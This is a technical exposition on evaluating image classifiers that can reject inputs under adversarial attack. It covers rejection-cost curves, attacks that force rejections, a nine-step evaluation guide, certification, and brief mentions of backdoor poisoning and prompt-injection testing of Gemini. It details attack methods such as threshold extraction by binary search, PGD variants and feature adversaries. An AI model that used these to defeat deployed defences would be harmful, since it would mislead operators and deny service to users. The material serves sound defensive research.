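Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of $T$ inputs, most of them random draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker may insert others. The system answers or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label, but it never learns which inputs were inserted. The score is the number of wrong answers on any input plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input adds nothing.

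The lowest achievable total of errors and abstentions depends on whether the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. If it does, Goel and colleagues showed in earlier work that the total can be kept to the order of $d^2\log T$. If it does not, Edelman and Goel prove that for some classes, even with $d=1$, no system can have an expected total below order $\sqrt{T}$. For half-planes, where a straight line separates two classes of points in a plane, they give a method with a total of about $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million inputs would lead to about 1,000 errors and abstentions at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate and 10,000 at the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

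The $\sqrt{T}$ limit comes from an attacker who makes ordinary inputs impossible to recognise. The stream consists of about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with inputs from a different distribution. Only one block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the attacker inserts all the others. Abstaining on an input is therefore a mistake with probability about $1/\sqrt{T}$. The attacker also arranges the labels so that answering is a mistake with probability of the same order, and what the system learns in one block does not help in the next. Over $T$ inputs, either choice leads to a total of order $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes.

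These totals grow more slowly than the stream, so a system that keeps learning can abstain on a shrinking share of ordinary inputs. In a stream of 100 million ordinary inputs, a threshold that always rejects 1% would reject a million, while a system at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate would make only about 10,000 errors and abstentions. But the system can improve only because it receives the correct label after every input, including those on which it abstained, and because one classifier in the known class fits all the labels.

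## The cost of rejecting inputs that could have been classified

Robust error with detection does not count rejecting a perturbed image as an error, however small the perturbation. A system could therefore score very well by accepting only images that are exactly clean. It would be of little use, because it would also reject images slightly changed by sensor noise or re-saving. An attacker could also disable it by making small changes to images so that it rejects them.

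Chen and colleagues found that one published defence comes close to this extreme. The defence, a confidence-calibrated network for MNIST, rejected only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. But for 99.3% of the test digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, or about five grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, made the network reject the digit.

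The fading labels used in training explain this behaviour. The original MNIST tests used a threshold of 0.85. The training target for the true class drops below that at a distance of about 0.005 from the clean digit, and is 0.55 at a distance of 0.02. Consistent with this, counting rejections within 0.004 of the clean digit as errors raised the error only from 24.5% to 25.2%, but counting those within 0.02 raised it to 99.4%.

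### A price that falls with distance

Chen and colleagues give each rejection a loss between 0 and 1. This rejection loss depends on the size $r$ of the perturbation and never increases as $r$ grows. The reasoning is that a system should be able to classify a slightly altered image, while rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. They use two forms, a step and a ramp:

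$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

The step function gives a rejection the same penalty as a wrong answer when the perturbation is at most a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget, and no penalty when it is larger. With the ramp function, the penalty falls gradually as the perturbation grows, and falls faster for larger $t$.

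The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks the most costly perturbation for each image:

$$L_\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}c_n(\delta),\qquad c_n(\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g(x_n+\delta)=y_n\\ \ell(\|\delta\|) & \text{if } g(x_n+\delta)=\bot\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An attacker who can't get a wrong answer accepted looks for the smallest perturbation that the system rejects, because that rejection costs the most. Here are five invented images with a budget of 8:

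| Image | What the attacker can achieve | Only clean rejections cost | Step, $\alpha_0=0.1$ | Ramp, $t=1$ | Ramp, $t=4$ | Every rejection costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A rejection, at distance 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1 |
| C | A rejection, at distance 0.4 or more | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1 |
| D | An accepted wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
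| E | A rejection without any change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The same system facing the same attacker has a loss anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the price of a rejection. A developer often doesn't know that price in advance, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve from which a user can compute the loss for any price. For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an image counts as an error if the system rejects some version within $\alpha\varepsilon$, or accepts a wrong answer anywhere within $\varepsilon$:

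$$s(\alpha)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[g(x_n+\delta)=\bot],\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[g(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}]\Big\}$$

The robustness curve plots $1-s(\alpha)$. In the example, it starts at 60%. It drops to 40% at $\alpha=0.05$, where the attacker can force a rejection of image C, and to 20% at $\alpha=0.5$, where the attacker can do the same to image B.

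At $\alpha=0$, the only rejection that counts as an error is that of a clean image, so $s(0)$ is the robust error with detection. At $\alpha=1$, every rejection within the budget counts, so $s(1)$ is the standard robust error with "reject" treated as a wrong answer. Adding a reject option can't lower $s(1)$, because wherever the underlying network is wrong, the system either gives the same wrong answer or rejects, and both are errors. For a classifier that always answers, the curve is flat.

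For a step loss, the total robust loss is simply $s(\alpha_0)$. For a ramp, it is

$$L_\varepsilon=t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha,$$

which for $t=1$ is the area under the error curve. In the example, that area is $0.4\times0.05+0.6\times0.45+0.8\times0.5=0.69$, as in the table.

### One attack for refusals and one for wrong answers

Measuring the curve takes two attacks per image. The outer attack searches within $\varepsilon$ of the image for a version that the system accepts but misclassifies. For a system with a confidence threshold, this is the maximum-confidence attack. The inner attack searches within $\alpha\varepsilon$ for a version that the system rejects, so against a confidence threshold it minimizes the largest class probability. The image counts as an error if either attack succeeds. The outer attack needs to run only once, but the inner attack has to run again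 for each $\alpha$.

The inner attack has to suit the defence, just as the outer one does. Chen and colleagues raise the probability of the "reject" class when attacking a network that has this extra class, and lower the rectified confidence when attacking rectified rejection. A weak inner attack makes the curve too high everywhere except at $\alpha=0$.

Attacks that force a classifier to reject inputs have received less attention than attacks that make it confidently wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "underconfidence attack" on availability, which makes a model so uncertain that its operators disregard its outputs. But the paper implements only the opposite attack, and its follow-up, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), acknowledges that the underconfidence attack remained theoretical.

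On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the calibrated network's error had already reached 100% at $\alpha=0.05$. With a budget of 8/255, that is a change of 0.4/255, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who must submit such a file couldn't make it. The result at $\alpha=0.15$, a change of 1.2/255, is more relevant to that attacker, and the error there was also 100%.

### Rejecting inconsistent predictions

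Chen and colleagues also propose a defence, consistent-prediction rejection, which works with any adversarially trained network:

1. Classify the input.
2. Run a short PGD search within a small "consistency radius" of the input, trying to change the predicted class.
3. Reject the input if the class changes. Otherwise return the original prediction.

This is a practical version of the previous section's rule, which rejects everything near the decision boundary. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had already tested such a rule in *Playing it Safe*, as a baseline for a network that learns when to abstain. They pointed out its main drawback, which is that the system must attack every input before answering. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues use ten PGD steps, so each answer takes twelve forward and ten backward passes instead of one forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass,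 the defence needs about 32 times as much computation per answer.

They set the consistency radius to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images. On CIFAR-10 this gave a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, less than a fifth of the attacker's budget. The table compares the defence with a confidence threshold on the same two kinds of network, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES:

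| CIFAR-10 system | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Robust accuracy with detection, 16/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 if every rejection is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
| With a confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% | – |
| With consistent-prediction rejection | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% | at most 44.4% |
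| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 48.7% | 15.2% | 48.7% |
| With a confidence threshold | 9.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% | – |
| With consistent-prediction rejection | 9.6% | 57.1% | 21.9% | at most 45.9% |

The new defence does about seven percentage points better than a confidence threshold at either budget if rejecting a perturbed image doesn't count as an error. If every rejection counts as an error, it does about three points worse than the same network without a reject option.

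Most of the advantage remains when rejections count as errors only for small perturbations. For the first network, the error stayed at 43.3% for every tested $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.2, because the rejection band is narrow and close to the decision boundary. In an idealised two-class version with a perfect search, an image that is safe from accepted errors lies more than 82% of the budget away from the boundary, so the attacker would have to use about 65% of the budget to push it into the rejection band.

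On MNIST, the better defence depends on how heavily rejections are penalised. At a perturbation budget of 0.3 and a ramp of $t=4$, consistent-prediction rejection had a total robust loss of 0.059, compared with 0.087 for a confidence threshold on the same kind of network. At $t=1$, where the penalty falls more slowly as the perturbation grows, consistent-prediction rejection did worse, with a loss of 0.295 compared with 0.117. Chen and colleagues explain that small changes to MNIST digits are easy to classify correctly, but their defence tends to reject large changes, and a slowly falling ramp penalises those rejections more.

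The same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks on it, and the defence is hard to attack. The PGD search inside it has no simple gradient, so the adaptive attacks run that search exactly but calculate gradients as if it left the image unchanged. If that approximation is poor, the attacks could miss adversarial examples. The outer attacks largely agree, which is somewhat reassuring. For the first CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack left 60.7% robust accuracy with detection, two searches for confident mistakes left 57.5% and 57.4%, and all of them together left 56.7%. The attacks agreed much less on the calibrated network.

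The inner attacks gave less consistent results. On MNIST at $\alpha=1$, an attack that looks for inconsistent predictions left an accuracy of 65.8% on one network but 0.4% on another trained differently. An attack that lowers the confidence both before and after the defence's search left 12.3% and 5.1% on the same two networks. When the best attack varies this much between similar networks, a new attack could well force more rejections.

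### A fixed cost per rejection

A simpler approach is to keep Chow's fixed rejection loss under attack, so that every rejection has the same loss $d$, whether or not the input is clean. With $d=0.2$, the losses for the five images in the example are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 0.2, an average of 0.32. But a system that rejected everything would do better, with an average of 0.20. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the rejection of a clean image the full loss of 1.

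Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024) analyse the fixed cost for two-class linear classifiers in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*. In the notation of the earlier linear model, the attacker can lower an image's margin $m$ by $S$, and the system rejects margins between $-q$ and $q$. The cost is 1 if $m$ is below $S-q$, because the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted. It is $d$ if $m$ is between $S-q$ and $S+q$, because the attacker can only force a rejection, and 0 if $m$ is above $S+q$.

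This cost is flat apart from two jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly and training needs a smoother substitute. The substitute is "calibrated" if nearly minimising it for each input also nearly minimises the real cost. Shah and colleagues prove that no differentiable convex function of the margin is calibrated for this cost. That rules out the logistic loss, the two-class form of the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

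Chow's rule shows where convex losses fail. Take $d=0.2$ and an input that belongs to the positive class with a probability just under 0.8. The system should reject it, so the substitute must be lowest at a log-odds value that the attacker can't push out of the rejection band, which means at most $q-S$. If the probability is just over 0.8, the substitute must be lowest above $q+S$. At exactly 0.8, a convex loss would have to be equally low at both places and therefore everywhere between them. But values in between are costly, because the attacker can force a rejection if the label is positive and a wrong answer if it is negative. (Shah and colleagues place this jump at a probability of 0.5, which is stricter than Chow's rule, but convex losses fail in either case.)

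They also rule out substitute losses whose expected value is always quasi-concave, meaning it has no dip in the middle. The expected value is then lowest at one end of the range, where the system gives a confident answer, so it never favours rejection. These losses do work against an attacker when the system has no reject option.

The researchers suggest two candidates, the shifted double sigmoid and the shifted double ramp. Both fall in two stages, roughly from a wrong answer to a rejection and from a rejection to a right answer, and both include an extra margin for the attacker's shift. The researchers support them with plots and tests on artificial points in a plane, but not with a proof. The average cost did not fall below $d$, the cost of rejecting everything, in any of the reported tests. In one test with $d=0.2$, the trained classifier rejected every point, attacked or not, at a cost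 of exactly 0.2.

Another way to discourage refusals is to require the system to answer a certain share of attacked inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* aims for the lowest error on accepted attacked inputs at a required acceptance rate. This requirement is meaningful only if the attacker also tries to force refusals, but the paper's main tests use AutoAttack, which tries only to change the label.

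### When a refusal is cheap

Laidlaw and Feizi argue that rejecting an attacked input should carry no penalty because a refusal is much better than a wrong answer. A medical system can request further tests, and a self-driving car can avoid an unfamiliar object, stop, or hand control to a person. Chen and colleagues use a self-driving car to argue the opposite. If the car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, it may have no suitable response, and someone has to intervene. The two papers differ on how burdensome the intervention is and how often an attacker can cause it.

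Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give a simple formula for the average cost of an answer,

$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}},$$

where $a$ is the share of inputs that the system refuses and passes to a fallback. They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. At the calibrated MNIST network's clean rejection rate of 1.82%, the average answer would take about 19 times as long as an automatic one. If an attacker forced refusals on 99.3% of inputs, it would take about 994 times as long.

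Free rejection is therefore reasonable when a person reviews the refusals, the decisions can wait, and the attacker can't submit enough inputs to overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 digits a day and normally refuses about 182, which go to reviewers. An attacker who alters 1,000 of those digits raises the number of refusals to about 1,160. Lorenz and colleagues describe the same danger for an app store that sends uncertain malware scans to human reviewers, where flooding the reviewers would delay updates and new apps from every developer.

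Their own attacks work during training. The attacker plants a hidden trigger that later makes a certifier, a program that checks whether a prediction is provably robust, refuse any input containing it. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough. Small changes to inputs made the calibrated network refuse them even without poisoning. The model's owner can also use refusals to harm people. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an institution that deliberately lowers a model's confidence on selected kinds of input to deny service.

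Some systems always give an answer, for instance by passing rejected inputs to a simpler and more robust fallback model. An attacker who can make the main model reject every input then reduces the system's accuracy to that of the fallback. If the main model is right 95% of the time and the fallback 70%, accuracy falls to 70% without the attacker having to make the main model misclassify anything.

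Allowing rejections without penalty is hardest to justify when the system must act before anyone can help. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres for each second its driver takes to respond. If the car can stop safely, rejecting one suspicious sign may still be better than misreading it. But if stickers on many signs can force rejections, the driver has to take over repeatedly, and the car can no longer drive itself on that road.

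## How to run the evaluation

Two guides still shape how researchers test defences against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues published the first, a checklist, in February 2019, and expected the common mistakes to change with time. In the second, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

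More recent guidance focuses on how researchers run their attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns of mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation, and offers a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that results are particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details. Using a threshold adds more possible errors, and a nine-step evaluation can catch most of them.

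### 1. State the attacker's aim, knowledge and budget

The evaluator first writes down what counts as a successful attack (usually an accepted wrong answer), the norm and size of the perturbation budget, and what the attacker knows. The attacker should know the weights, the rejection rule and its threshold τ. Otherwise the defence may look robust only because the attacker lacks information that would not stay secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

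An attacker with a copy of the network can easily estimate the rejection threshold τ by binary search. The attacker blends an accepted image with a rejected one, submits the midpoint to the system, and repeats this on whichever half contains the switch from acceptance to rejection. Ten queries locate the switch to within a thousandth of the path between the two images, and the network's confidence at that point is very close to τ.

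Stating the attack's norm keeps readers from mistaking robustness to one kind of change for robustness in general. In *Learning to Verify*, a second network checks the classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, it missed 57% of the adversarial examples in an adaptive attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but 96% in an attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.

### 2. Separate the data and freeze the threshold

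*Learning to Verify* splits its labelled training images into 70% for training, 15% for choosing among versions of the detector and 15% for setting thresholds. It uses the official test images only for the final evaluation.

Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so a threshold set on training images would be too high. The system would then reject more than 1% of its correct answers on new images. It would also reject more attacks, and so look more robust than a system that accepts 99% of its correct answers.

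Duplicate images can undo this separation. Wan and Yang compared file hashes, short fingerprints of each file's contents, to make sure no image had two roles. They also disclosed that earlier reports had used the same test images. Researchers can adapt to a test set they reuse, even unintentionally.

The weights, the score and τ must be final before the first attack on the test images, or τ may end up tuned to those attacks. Attacks on the development images can still guide the design.

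### 3. Measure the system on clean inputs

The evaluator then measures the TPR on fresh images, because sampling error can move it away from the target, and reports it with the clean rejection rate and clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detectors caught at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and that false alarms on clean images stayed "under 55%". A user who saw only the detection rate would not know that the system might reject half of all clean images.

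### 4. Attack the complete system

The attack's objective has to match the rejection rule, whether that rule uses the classifier's confidence or a separate score. If the network has an extra "reject" class, a wrong class must score higher than both the "reject" class and the true class for the attack to succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Many of the evaluations they examined used losses without this property, so even a perfect search could have returned a failed attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent for a classifier with a threshold, as in the earlier cat example.

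They also advise starting with the simplest attack and adding terms only when it fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. In one simple attack on detectors, called the feature adversary, the attacker picks a clean image from another class and perturbs the original image until an inner layer of the network responds to both images in nearly the same way. A detector that reads that layer then has little information to distinguish the attacked image from a clean one.

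AutoAttack is a convenient addition because its settings are fixed and it combines four different attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) chose it for reasons like these, citing the 2019 checklist. But AutoAttack searches only for inputs that change the label, so it can miss inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

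### 5. Vary the search and keep the worst result for each image

A single attack run mostly tests the settings it used. The evaluator should try several step sizes, including large ones, and start from the clean image as well as from at least ten random points. Targeting each wrong class separately also helps. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expected gradient attacks to need up to 1,000 iterations, but mention a case that took a million.

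The evaluation needs gradient-free attacks because a defence can hide its gradients. It also needs transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a similar undefended network and submits them to the defended one. Random noise is a useful extra check but a weak test by itself. If one perturbation in a billion defeats a system, a million random trials will miss it more than 99.9% of the time.

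Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. *Learning to Verify* reports that its detector missed 57.2%, 57.5% and 57.1% of adversarial examples from three attacks on CIFAR-10. All three used gradients to optimise against the same detector, so their similar results do not rule out a weakness the attacks share.

Non-adaptive attacks are still worth running alongside adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences of a language model against instructions hidden in the data it reads. Non-adaptive attacks did better than adaptive ones in 8 of 24 comparisons.

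For each image, the evaluator keeps the worst result from any run:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{a}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{attack } a \text{ gets a wrong answer accepted on } x_n].$$

Keeping the worst result for each image across all attacks can give a higher attack success rate than taking the highest rate of any single attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 300 of 1,000 and another on images 201 to 450. Their success rates are 30% and 25%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 45%. Keeping the worst result per image also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another.

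### 6. Check whether the search has converged

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack iterations. If the success rate rises, the attack needed more iterations. A plot of success rate against iterations should level off.

A search can level off far below the true error, however. Stutz and colleagues ran a plain version of their confidence-seeking attack on SVHN, without momentum or backtracking:

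| Network | 60 iterations | 300 iterations | Worst result per image, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 29.9% | 30.8% | 56.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 2.6% | 2.6% | 39.1% |

Using five times as many iterations made almost no difference, so both searches would have passed the doubling test, but for the calibrated network, the combined attacks found 15 times as many errors. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the test with other step sizes, starting points and search methods, and count the new images each run breaks. If the last few runs still break new images, the reported error is too low.

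Comparing attacks can reveal other faults. A gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on an image where the gradient attacks fail, and if it does, gradient masking is a likely cause. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. *A Few Large Shifts* reports that an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 25.8% accuracy under a single-step attack and 47.2% under the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack, while PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The Carlini-Wagner attack was probably poorly tuned for this budget, so a detector's success against it would be weak evidence of robustness.

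Evaluators should also test a newly designed attack on a system known to be weak. If the attack fails there, its failure against the new defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

### 7. Try budgets at which the attack must succeed

If the number of accepted wrong answers falls as the perturbation budget grows, the attack's search is failing, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The number of rejected images cannot be used for this check, since it can rise and then fall even when the attack works properly.

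With an unlimited perturbation budget, the attacker can replace the image with a clean image of another class that the system accepts and labels correctly. That label is wrong for the original image, so if the measured error stays below 100%, the attack is broken.

This check needs a larger perturbation budget for a rejecting system than for an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues note that no classifier can do better than guessing when each pixel can change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the attacker can turn any picture solid grey. But a system with a reject option may reject the grey picture. The attacker is guaranteed to succeed only when each pixel can change by 1, which is enough to turn any image into any other.

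### 8. Report several scores and thresholds, with fair baselines

A result at one threshold does not show how much a small change in that threshold would cost or gain. *A Few Large Shifts* reports four settings of its detector. Under the single-step attack, the results were:

| Clean images flagged | Attacked images caught | Clean accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
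| 25% | 99.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 48.8% |

Going from 5% to 10% catches another 9.3% of attacks and lowers clean accuracy by about four points, while going from 25% to 50% catches another 0.7% and lowers clean accuracy by 23 points.

The evaluator should report both the thresholded robust error and the robust error with detection at each threshold. If refusals cause serious problems, the evaluator should also report the robustness curve.

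Baselines should have the same reject option as the new system, at the same TPR. If only the new system has a threshold, the threshold's effect will be mistaken for an effect of the new training method. Evaluators should also attack each baseline's own score. *Learning to Verify* attacked the scores of four simple detectors, and at least 98% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 got past each one. Stutz and colleagues tested two older detectors with attacks that targeted only the classifier, so those detectors may be even weaker than reported.

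If another researcher has lowered a baseline's accuracy with a better attack, the evaluation should use the lower figure. A quick comparison with the best ordinary classifier at half the perturbation budget can also expose an implausible claim before publication.

Other people can look for stronger attacks if the evaluator releases the trained model, τ, the code and all the attack settings. In one 2018 re-evaluation, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated existing ones.

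### 9. Give the uncertainty

An error rate measured on 1,000 images is an estimate. If the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted on 381 of them, the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.381\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.381\times0.619}{1000}}=0.381\pm0.030,$$

or about 35% to 41%. Halving the width takes four times as many images.

Two systems tested on the same images allow a sharper comparison. Suppose a baseline fails on 411 images. Its interval is 38% to 44%, which overlaps the first. But if 341 of the failures are on the same images, the new system fails alone on 40 and the baseline fails alone on 70. The 95% interval for the difference is then

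$$\frac{70-40}{1000}\pm\frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{70+40-\frac{(70-40)^2}{1000}}=0.030\pm0.020.$$

The baseline's error is therefore about one to five points higher. Treating the two samples as independent would have given a margin of error of 4.3 points, too wide to tell which classifier has the lower error.

Retraining the same system can also change the result. In *Learning to Verify*, the detector's miss rate on adversarial CIFAR-10 examples had a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points over three training runs. Sampling 1,000 examples would alone give a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the trained systems probably differed too.

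These intervals don't account for the error that a weak attack introduces. In the 2023 re-test, a better attack search lowered the calibrated network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 16 points, about five times the sampling margin above.

### What a proof adds

An attack that gets a wrong answer accepted proves that the system fails on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is robust there. Attacks therefore give a lower bound on the worst-case error for the tested images. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) found that adaptive attacks had broken most detectors, and sought an upper bound on this error in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*.

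Their network has an extra "reject" class. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, state the condition for certifying an image. With $h_\bot$ as the logit for "reject", it is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(\max\{h_y(x+\delta),\,h_\bot(x+\delta)\}-h_k(x+\delta)\Big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } k\ne y.$$

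If this holds, at every permitted perturbation the true class or "reject" scores at least as high as every wrong class, so no attack within the budget can get a wrong answer accepted.

Computing the minimum exactly takes too long for large networks, so verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound. Interval bound propagation does this by computing, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take. This loses information about how units vary together. If two units both copy a pixel that may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the separate intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2.

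A verifier can therefore fail on a safe image. Baharlouei and colleagues applied the method to 400 points, using two versions of a small network that they describe as equivalent. It failed on 13 points with the two-layer version and on 21 with the three-layer version. If the versions are equivalent, at least eight of those 21 points were safe.

Attacks and proofs together bound the worst-case rate of accepted wrong answers. If attacks break 381 of 1,000 images and a verifier certifies 400 others, the rate is between 38.1% and 60.0%, because it is unknown whether the remaining 219 images can be broken.

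A certificate covers only the tested images, the stated norm and the stated budget. A system can also reject the clean image and still be certified, so a network that rejects everything would be certified on every tested image. Clean accuracy and the clean rejection rate are therefore as necessary as in an ordinary evaluation. Certification also usually requires a network trained for the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences seemed far more robust than certified ones.

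### A sample results table

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a CIFAR-10 model and a baseline on the same 1,000 images, and attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The evaluator sets each threshold on 5,000 separate clean images and calculates all errors under attack from the worst result for each test image.

| | Model, no threshold | Model, 99% TPR target | Model, 95% TPR target | Baseline, 99% TPR target |
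|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | – | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Measured TPR | 100% | 98.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Clean rejection rate | 0% | 5.0% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Correct, of all clean images | 88.0% | 87.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| Correct, of accepted clean images | 88.0% | 91.6% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Accepted wrong answer, of all images | 46.0% | 38.1% | 32.5% | 41.1% |
| Thresholded robust error | 46.0% | 39.4% | 35.2% | 42.4% |
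| Robust error with detection | 46.0% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Each error under attack has a sampling margin of about three points. A second table shows how the 381 accepted wrong answers at the 99% target accumulated:

| Runs included so far | Images with an accepted wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 80 |
| Standard PGD | 262 |
| Maximum-confidence search, 500 iterations | 349 |
| The same search, 1,000 iterations | 351 |
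| Two more step sizes and ten random starts | 372 |
| A separate search for each wrong class | 379 |
| Gradient-free and transfer attacks | 381 |

At the 99% target, the model rejects 5% of ordinary images, including about 1% of those it would have labelled correctly. It accepts and correctly labels 87% of ordinary images. An attacker who knows the threshold can get a wrong answer accepted on at least 38% of images. The baseline does about three points worse at the same target, give or take two points.

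The stricter threshold lowers the thresholded robust error by another 4.2 points, but it lowers the robust error with detection by only 1.3 points because the system now rejects 36 more images that it had labelled correctly.

The second table shows why the doubling test was not enough. Going from 500 to 1,000 iterations broke only two more images, but new step sizes and starting points broke another 21. With standard PGD alone, the measured rate of accepted wrong answers would have been 26%. The last group of attacks broke two images that every gradient search had missed, and the evaluator should examine both for signs of gradient masking. No verifier has certified any of the other 619 images, so the true rate is at least 38% but has no proven upper limit.
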